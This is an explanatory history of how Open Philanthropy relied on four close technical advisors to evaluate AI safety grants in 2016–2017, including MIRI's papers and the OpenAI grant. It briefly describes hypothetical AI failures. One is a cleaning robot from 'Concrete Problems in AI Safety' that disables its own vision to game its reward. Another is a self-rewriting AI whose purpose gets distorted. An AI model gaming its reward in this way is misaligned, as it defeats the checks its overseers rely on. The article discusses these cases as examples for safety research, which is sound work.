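# How Open Philanthropy used close technical advisors to judge AI safety grants, 2016–2017

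## Why Open Philanthropy turned to a small group of advisors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American grantmaker. It began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. By 2016 the staff of GiveWell and of Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, ran it jointly, with Karnofsky as executive director. That year he made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) one of its main priorities. Some of the money would go to technical research on AI safety, meaning work to keep capable AI systems from causing unintended harm, and someone had to judge the quality of that research. In 2016 and 2017 Open Philanthropy relied on four researchers whom Karnofsky knew well to do this: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah.

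Two program officers worked with Karnofsky on AI grants. Daniel Dewey was responsible for AI risk, and Nick Beckstead's main field was scientific research. They found one grantee, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), especially hard to judge. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of very capable AI. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research on the theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making, under an agenda called Agent Foundations. MIRI worked outside academia, and its papers often fit no established subfield. Open Philanthropy wrote of its 2016 grant to MIRI that few people clearly had the right background to evaluate these papers.

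### The four advisors

When MIRI announced that grant in September 2016, it listed the advisors as Amodei at OpenAI, Olah at Google Brain, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley (MIRI 2016). Amodei had moved twice in about a year, from Baidu's Silicon Valley lab to Google Brain and then to OpenAI.

It is hard to say when each of them began advising, because the advising grew out of friendships. Amodei's role goes back furthest. In January 2014 GiveWell (2014) described him as its "informal scientific advisor," but for the life sciences. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford studying proteins, and he suggested readings and made introductions while Karnofsky learned how biomedical research worked. By the first half of 2015 he was reading AI safety proposals for Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt, a doctoral student, had the title of science advisor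 by August 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), and his Stanford page mentions part-time consulting for the funder. Christiano first helped as a volunteer. An early progress update, now on Coefficient Giving's website, mentions several conversations he had in the field of computer science while the funder was briefly exploring meta-research, the study of how research is done, in the "harder" sciences. Karnofsky was calling Olah a technical advisor by May 2016, and Christiano by June.

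### The 2013 meeting with MIRI

Amodei and Steinhardt had views about MIRI long before anyone asked them to review its papers. On October 27, 2013, Karnofsky brought them to a meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky starts by saying he called the meeting because he kept having conversations with Amodei and Steinhardt in which they agreed that something MIRI was doing was "a bad strategy." He added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

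Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's work was likely to make AI turn out better, and whether MIRI was recruiting the right people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also doubted that engineers had to build safety into a system from the start, since more technical safety work would let them add it later in development. Amodei considered a hypothetical neural network, built by Google, that could see about as well as a person. Nobody would understand exactly what went on inside it, but he was skeptical that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous.

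Yudkowsky replied that a system can behave well ten thousand times in simulation and then fail when the context changes to the real world, because real-world conditions don't come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The problem is worse for an AI that rewrites its own code, since any rewrite could permanently distort its purpose.

MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted and Yudkowsky answered point by point. Yudkowsky's examples included an AI that optimizes for smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found that class of failure implausible. They also thought that a system that only answers questions was relatively plausible to build, and that people could inspect its internal state without too much trouble. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be really hard to build.

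Two of the four people who later assessed MIRI's research had already taken positions against its strategy, and the head of the funder shared their doubts. Still, it would be easy to overstate the importance of this meeting, since MIRI took part willingly and years of thinking about a group's work help make a reviewer useful. Christiano's history was different. When Karnofsky asked what "Paul" (almost certainly Christiano) was doing, Muehlhauser answered that he was developing a piece of mathematics from a 2012 MIRI workshop.

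### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 all four advisors published a paper together, with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

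- It might knock over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to tell stray candy wrappers from stray cellphones, though it can only rarely ask the owners (scalable oversight).
- It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
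- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argued that it was usually most productive to treat accidents as practical problems with modern machine learning, in which systems learn from data. It warned that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. MIRI had built its agenda around scenarios much closer to those extreme ones.

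Within days, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that four of the paper's authors were "friends and technical advisors." He recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy "would be most excited to fund." The advisors had therefore helped write the standard they were applying. A researcher who proposed work on reward hacking would be reviewed by people who had just called reward hacking important, an advantage that MIRI's older agenda lacked. This was a sensible way to find good grants if the paper had picked the right problems, but the same four people could not provide much independent check on whether it had.

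### The case for trusting individuals

Karnofsky (2016) had explained his general approach to giving that spring in *Hits-based giving*. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a philanthropist does, so a funder should accept many failures. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he regarded them as equally promising.

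He concludes from this that deferring to expert opinion steers a funder toward causes that already have support. He also thinks few people should set strategy, because a decision that many people reach by compromise will probably be defensible but not extraordinary. Those few need deep knowledge of the field or, if they can't acquire it themselves, a "high-trust relationship" with someone who can. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors more or less filled that role.

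Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to personal ties. If he stopped taking advice from friends, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. As safeguards, he proposed telling decision-makers about relevant connections, looking hard for counterarguments, consulting staff without such connections, and, where practical, having key staff understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisors. The last safeguard was the difficult one to apply in AI. A month later, he admitted that his own intuitions about which mental abilities would be hard to reproduce in machines were "far behind" those of his technical advisors.

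Karnofsky didn't go to established experts because he thought there weren't any. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks mix technical and social questions, don't correspond to any recognizable near-term problem, and don't fall naturally within any branch of computer science.

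He had once believed close to the opposite. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer Open Philanthropy document behind that post, he recalled assuming that any topic so important must have experts somewhere, and that if they weren't endorsing MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He published a long critique of MIRI in 2012 partly on those grounds. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing those topics. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's. He expected researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of positive attention, and the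 criticisms he saw did not persuade him. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that his earlier assumption was wrong.

Some of this evidence reached Karnofsky through friends in the field, but the public response to Bostrom's book did not. Staff had also sought out senior academics, and Open Philanthropy published notes of its 2014 conversations with the computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. The bigger problem with the argument that nobody is an expert on AI risk is that it applies to the advisors too. Karnofsky more or less accepted this. He wrote that he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI, even though he was having others grade MIRI's research.

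The advisors had first-hand experience of machine learning and took the safety arguments seriously, which was an uncommon combination. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his May 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity, Karnofsky observed that the groups working on AI risk had little overlap with people experienced in mainstream machine learning.

### Scarce time and the "echo chamber"

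A more mundane reason in the same post was that Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but not enough senior staff time. Karnofsky saw few AI grants that were ready to make, so he planned to spend staff time on groundwork. He and his colleagues would talk to leading researchers, look into the few grants that were ready, study how earlier philanthropists had helped technical fields grow, and work with technical advisors on which problems mattered most and how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Later they hoped to fund academic centers, individual researchers, fellowships and policy analysis. On the technical problems, they were "beginning with close contacts" and meant to widen the conversation.

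One of his principles was to involve people with strong technical expertise deeply in the work. He pointed to a 2015 grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, in which a panel of experts chose the winners. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Amodei helped a program officer review the first-round applications before it committed any money.

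Open Philanthropy knew how to use a panel, but a panel suits a competition with nearly 300 applicants better than it suits Karnofsky's job in 2016, which was to work out what the important problems were. This work required long, speculative discussions that would do little for anyone's career. His friends were already having these discussions, while he thought a diverse group of leading researchers might never agree to them or might take years to assemble.

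In the post, Karnofsky listed as a risk the possibility that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber," with its closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing its view of the cause. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and Karnofsky belonged to it and had met several of the advisors through it. He called the risk a concern, though not a fatal one. As a partial remedy, he and his staff asked for conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, deliberately including likely critics. By May they had held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected and came away slightly more positive about their plans.

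The researchers' agreement offers only limited reassurance. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk, so the sample leaned toward sympathetic researchers. Most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. Their agreement suggests that working researchers did not find the plans foolish, but Karnofsky could not use it to judge whether his advisors were right on the points where they had thought harder than everyone else.

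### The 10% estimate

The advisors also influenced how much weight Open Philanthropy gave to AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He considered that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

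He looked at surveys first. In the one he found most useful, respondents estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most respondents were answering off the cuff. He also found extrapolations from trends in computing power of little use. He put much more weight on discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt.

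Over several months those three had been listing "core open problems," kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy hosted a meeting with three more early-career researchers, and the six continued refining the list together. A long list of unrelated problems would have suggested that transformative AI was far off. Karnofsky had the impression that the list was not clearly very long, that many of the problems might share solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Taken together, the group's own estimates implied a probability of 10% or more.

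Karnofsky said that a longer and more varied list, or lower odds from the advisors, would have changed his mind. But both the list and the odds depended mainly on the same few people, whom he described as relatively junior and not a representative sample. Staff also discussed the high-level conclusions with a significant number of other researchers, in confidential and often hurried conversations, and saw few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable.

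Karnofsky acknowledged that an outsider could check little of this. His view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations," and he did not expect the post to be highly convincing. Readers could look up the surveys, but the list of open problems was unpublished. Even with a copy, they would have had to trust that the advisors were among the stronger researchers in their fields, would notice important ideas from elsewhere, and accurately reported what their colleagues believed. Karnofsky had come to trust them on these points after knowing them for a long time. The only way he could think of for a reader to reach the same view was to build a similar relationship with technical advisors or become a technical expert.

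## How the 2016 review of MIRI worked and what it found

Outsiders can check much more of the MIRI review than of the timeline estimate, because Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of its decision and nine of the reviews. The decision was to give MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000 for general support. Good Ventures' award record, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the date as August 2016. Beckstead led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work of assessing MIRI's research agenda.

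### The five results

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All of them came from the Agent Foundations agenda, and four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰, so a sensible reasoner would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the definition of pi already settles the digit, so each answer has a probability of either 0 or 1.

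The four results on logical uncertainty were two finished papers, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"; an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors"; and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth item was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

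Open Philanthropy asked that the selection favor work by newer staff. A larger grant would have paid for more researchers, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether an additional hire was likely to contribute much. It also worried that older work might include collaborations with Christiano, which could cause confusion or conflicts of interest. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the sample could not represent all of MIRI's work.

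### Who judged what

Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. By its account, two outsiders reviewed each paper on logical uncertainty and one reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, for which it had trouble finding anyone with the right background. That makes seven external reviews from eight reviewers, a discrepancy Open Philanthropy did not explain.

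MIRI found logical induction more impressive than its older work, but had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Only Dewey and Christiano did, and both wrote reviews after MIRI presented the result to them in person.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, partly through many conversations with its staff. Once the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

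The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Beckstead emailed MIRI before the reviews began to explain the division, and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, later published the email. According to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Beckstead wanted the outsiders to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning under "deductive limitations," when a reasoner can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. He told MIRI that the outsiders would not be asked to judge the results' significance for AI risk. The advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was any good, and how much it would help with AI risk to do more work of this kind.

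Dividing the work this way made sense, since an expert on theorem-proving software may never have thought about AI risk. But the external reviews could support only Open Philanthropy's conclusions about MIRI's progress. To judge whether the agenda would make AI safer, Open Philanthropy relied on the advisors, Dewey, and what staff learned from talking with MIRI and other safety researchers.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external and four internal reviews of the three finished papers. Three of the four advisors gave permission to publish their reviews, and two of the six internal reviews of those papers are missing from the document. The reviews of "Optimal Predictors" and logical induction remained private.

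### The theorem-prover paper

Suppose a program may replace its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must also check its own successors, so the program needs to reason about proofs in a logic much like its own. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system strong enough for this reasoning cannot prove its own consistency.

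Fallenstein and Kumar got around the difficulty by assuming that some number n of nested, extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If a statement can be proved inside a copy of the logic by assuming n of these sets, then it is true as long as n + 1 of them exist. Each further level of self-checking requires one more set, so the number assumed at the start limits how long a chain of successors a program can trust. They built a prototype in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which software can check proofs.

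The external reviewer was impressed, and estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to begin such a project immediately, although one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and favored supporting further work. The reservations were that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that the authors did not seem to have built the proof checker such a program would need.

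Both internal reviewers also thought well of the paper, though they said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. Both questioned whether the problem would ever matter. One expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb. The other thought that systems reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the difficulty, and cited and agreed with an essay by Christiano on the question. When asked to compare the work with other approaches to safe AI, one reviewer rated it "Fairly typical" and the other "Less promising than usual."

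Soares replied that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI out of theorem provers. It used logic because logic was the best available tool for describing what programs do. He accepted that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that rules of thumb that approximate a failing method probably won't work well either.

### The papers on logical uncertainty

"Inductive Coherence" describes a program that estimates the probability of a mathematical statement and revises the estimate as it computes for longer. No program can assign probabilities to all such statements while fully obeying the usual rules of probability. The paper instead proves that a program can produce estimates that settle down in the long run and respect certain logical relationships between statements along the way.

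One external reviewer asked why these properties were the right ones. The program's running time also grew as a double exponential, and a user who stopped it early could not tell how close the estimate was to its final value. This reviewer had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, though not carefully, and wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities." The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area, however. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought the importance of the result was largely subjective.

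The published internal review placed the paper between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual." The reviewer saw little connection between safety and what a system would conclude given unlimited time. A system could meet MIRI's standard and still be certain of something false when it had to act. The reviewer preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is.

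Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could carry out at all, so even a program too slow to use was progress. That is a fair answer to the complaint about speed, but it does little to show why long-run guarantees would help with safety.

The online-learning paper is about a forecaster that predicts the results of computations by choosing among "experts," meaning rival prediction strategies. Each result arrives after a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. In one external reviewer's example, the result of step n takes exp(n) further steps to arrive, so by step T the forecaster has seen only about log T results, too few to tell which expert to follow. The paper therefore assumes that one expert is already making the best possible predictions given the results so far. With a further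 technical condition on how errors are scored, it shows that the forecaster's predictions eventually match that expert's.

This paper got the harshest reviews. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two." The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and a month or two to write a correct argument. This second reviewer also found several problems in the central proof, but suspected they were fixable.

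The two outsiders also disagreed about earlier research. The one who checked the proof listed nine related works and pointed out that an existing theorem covered some cases of unbounded delay. The other knew of no earlier paper on unbounded delays. Both thought the results were easy, but even these qualified academics found the work hard to relate to earlier research, which supports Open Philanthropy's complaint about evaluating MIRI.

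In the published internal review, the reviewer gave a rating of either "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance," because the technical contribution was too small. The reviewer still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore logical uncertainty, and added an argument in its favor after talking with other reviewers. So in at least this case, the advisors exchanged views before their reviews were final, and the exchange helped MIRI.

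When asked about better approaches, the same reviewer listed a paper by Christiano, three pieces of work by Steinhardt, and research by Venkat Chandrasekaran and Boaz Barak, but warned that this was "a very biased sampling of the literature." People naturally suggest research they know, but this meant that an internal reviewer was comparing MIRI's work with that of two of the funder's own advisors. The external reviewers might have suggested different comparisons, but they were asked only who else worked on similar questions.

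### The verdict and the size of the grant

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception, and "Optimal Predictors" received very mixed reviews. After discussion with the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors felt that a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

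The comparison fits the reviews of the online-learning paper fairly well. It fits the external review of the theorem-prover paper less well, since few graduate students are among the 20 or so people who could start such a project. It also applies only to the five submissions, which Open Philanthropy had deliberately weighted toward work by newer staff.

The advisors generally did not think solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought a solution could help but would be hard to reach. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's value particularly tentative and did not publish its detailed reasoning. Dewey wrote an essay on his own views the following year.

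Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. He had also been thinking about the relevant topics the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. If so, the other advisors' doubts should count for less, and Open Philanthropy included this possibility among its reasons for being unsure of its own assessment. Christiano's past collaboration with MIRI could have made him better informed, more sympathetic, or both.

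Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the technical review, although it thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000, about what it expected to recommend for stronger academic grantees, to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. The grant was still large relative to MIRI's spending of roughly $2 million a year. In 2017, Open Philanthropy replaced it with $3.75 million over three years.

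Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had less to do with the five submissions. MIRI had been writing about value alignment in depth since at least 2001, when few others paid it much attention. It had attracted researchers to the field, and it took an unusually pessimistic approach that Open Philanthropy thought someone should pursue. Some of MIRI's staff had started a new agenda closer to machine learning, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The advisors also had a say in this decision, and they and Open Philanthropy's staff generally agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of its early work on value alignment.

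### MIRI's predictions and reply

In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. Soares had expected something like this when Beckstead asked him in advance how likely each group was to call each paper good, bad or "meh." For the online-learning paper, Soares gave an 8% chance that an external reviewer would say "good," 57% for "meh" and 35% for "bad." He also predicted complaints that the authors had ignored standard simplifications. One external reviewer and the internal reviewer made that complaint.

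His other forecasts were less accurate. He had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one of them found gaps in the online-learning proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax," and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He gave the theorem-prover paper a 10% chance of a good external review, but its only external reviewer was enthusiastic. Nobody can score the forecasts precisely because there were very few reviewers and they didn't use his categories.

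The forecasts imply that a disappointing review would be weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. As an illustration, suppose that excellent work of this kind has an 8% chance of a good review and mediocre work has a 2% chance. A disappointing review is then 92% likely for excellent work and 98% likely for mediocre work, so it barely helps to distinguish them. MIRI could therefore accept most of the criticisms and remain confident in the research.

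In an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores, which reviewers would look at and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, asking outsiders how hard a result was to derive is the wrong way to judge it. A funder who accepts this has little left to judge by. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as speaking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers.

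Soares objected, more specifically, that reviewing the two finished papers on logical uncertainty separately missed what MIRI found interesting about them. He agreed that neither was very compelling alone, but he had counted them as a single result. One paper covered respecting logical relationships between statements and the other covered learning from observed patterns, and the obvious methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible. Working on that conflict led MIRI to logical induction.

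That left room on his list for another paper, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem," which a leading AI conference had accepted. It concerned whether players in a game who learn about one another can each start with beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good external review, higher than for any paper Open Philanthropy sent out. In the comments under MIRI's fundraising post that autumn, he said Open Philanthropy had left it out because it didn't meet other criteria. The paper drew on work that included a 2015 paper co-written by Christiano, so the rule about his collaborations may have counted against it, but Soares did not say so.

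In the same thread, Soares described what he called an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical output, whoever read them. Staff thought he meant only the external reviews. MIRI was then surprised that the decision gave significant weight to the internal reviews, and Open Philanthropy did not expect this reaction. Soares added that MIRI hadn't talked much with Amodei, Olah or Steinhardt about the reasoning behind its agenda. This weakens the case for relying on their judgments of the agenda's relevance, which outsiders had not assessed.

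A skeptical commenter named Gregory found it hard to imagine a fairer review of MIRI. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and outside experts had reviewed the papers. Gregory thought that if MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey, it was unlikely to convince the wider AI community.

Soares admitted that the gap with Dewey had surprised him as well, and took much of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research by working backward from particular failures. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares discovered that Dewey's understanding was very different from what Soares thought he had explained.

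## How advisors' views entered the larger grants of 2017

In July 2017 Dewey published an essay giving his own assessment of MIRI's approach. Other staff, the technical advisors and MIRI had commented on a draft, and many of them disagreed with it or with one another. Dewey thought it very likely that parts of the essay were mistaken, though he didn't know which. He published it without a long revision so that people outside a small group of colleagues could correct him.

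### Dewey's essay on MIRI's approach

The essay covers what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design," the part of Agent Foundations that seeks a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey put the case for this work in his own words because he had often left conversations with MIRI without a crisp version. He argued that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough. Designers without a satisfying account of reasoning will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should understand reasoning first.

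Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted the work would apply to real systems. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix its faults. The closest precedent was AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was promising much more than inspiration.

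Dewey also gave weight to the shortage of enthusiasts among AI researchers, and here the advisors' assessment was "probably the single biggest data point." He was only moderately confident that the external reviewers' opinions didn't come from social or communication problems. He had talked with the advisors in much more depth, and was more confident that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste. But according to Soares, most of the advisors had talked little with MIRI about its agenda.

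Dewey was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed their lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't explain away the cool response to MIRI's other work, because he had no comparable evidence that that work was good. His evidence on decision theory came mostly from a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, so in both cases he was relying on a few people he trusted.

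Because of these doubts, Dewey saw about a 20% chance that MIRI's work would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI, assuming the work matured and people did little other alignment research. He halved the figure to 10% because he expected other research to meet the same need. He instead favored training systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague one would be enough to predict that people don't approve of being killed. Dewey said his views on this were "heavily based" on the writing of Christiano, one of the funder's advisors, who had therefore supplied the main alternative that made MIRI's work look less necessary.

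A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano agreed with the basic point, but said that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize usefully and that many of their problems would eventually come up for MIRI too. Soares defended basic theory by pointing out that Bayesian probability is useful in machine learning. He also said that a serious design flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work or was visibly unsafe, rather than a catastrophe.

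Dewey still thought a 10% chance was worth paying for, especially since few other funders would support the work. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him, and he was ambivalent about funding it to do more research of this kind.

### The renewal of MIRI's grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had expected to renew the smaller grant and do a deeper reassessment after two years. It attributed increasing its support sooner than expected largely to "a very positive review" of logical induction, the result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016.

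The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom at least one close advisor and the machine learning community generally considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria so well and was so excited about MIRI's technical research. On balance, its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it skeptical of that research. It also increased the grant because it had by then made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

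The advisors did not have a veto, since one outside reviewer's opinion moved the decision against the balance of theirs. But an advisor helped establish that the reviewer was worth listening to. A researcher with the same public reputation might have had less effect if none of the advisors had rated them highly. Open Philanthropy named neither the advisor nor the reviewer. The endorsement is more convincing if the advisor was skeptical of MIRI, because he was then praising the judgment of someone who disagreed with him, and less convincing if he was Christiano, the most optimistic of the four.

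It also didn't say how many similarly qualified people had read about logical induction and been unimpressed. One enthusiast out of two readers would be much better evidence than one out of twenty. This matters somewhat less under Karnofsky's approach of looking for rare, very large successes. Open Philanthropy concluded that there was a much more robust case for MIRI's research having a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable," not that the research was good. One well-informed enthusiast can support the claim of a nontrivial chance even if most other experts are unimpressed.

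The grant limited MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the annual payment was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy had already made a far larger grant that March, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, 60 times the 2016 grant to MIRI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, started in 2015, that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. It had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. In return for the grant, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, would oversee its work on safety and governance.

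Open Philanthropy (2017) said it wanted to be closely involved with OpenAI, one of the few industry organizations that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field, and employed top researchers. It expected such organizations to give safety researchers a good place to work, make AI safety more respectable, and help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and would generally argue for promising alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

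At its launch, OpenAI emphasized distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks from AI, or might increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI later published material closer to the second view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between the two organizations.

Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits for its description of an important lab, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors." It thought Vicarious might also qualify but couldn't be confident because the company published too little. Before deciding on the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy talked with the advisors, OpenAI's leaders, and other AI labs and safety organizations. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI by then. It did not report what any of the advisors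 thought of the grant.

The advisors also had a less direct influence, through the timeline estimate they had helped Karnofsky form. The grant made most sense if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, in which case Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important.

Open Philanthropy published much less scrutiny of OpenAI than of MIRI. It mentioned no reviews of OpenAI's research comparable to those behind MIRI's $500,000 grant, and said it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on the size of the OpenAI grant. It treated the two differently mainly because the case for the OpenAI grant "hinges on" the partnership rather than a line of research. It thought a position close to OpenAI would help it respond to many possible futures that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

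That is a good reason not to grade OpenAI's papers, but a weaker one for publishing so little other evidence, because the case for a partnership also depends on claims that people can examine. Someone experienced with nonprofit boards could have judged how much influence one director was likely to have, and AI researchers outside Open Philanthropy's circle could have ranked the labs. Open Philanthropy may have asked such people privately, since it consulted several organizations, but readers could not assess their answers.

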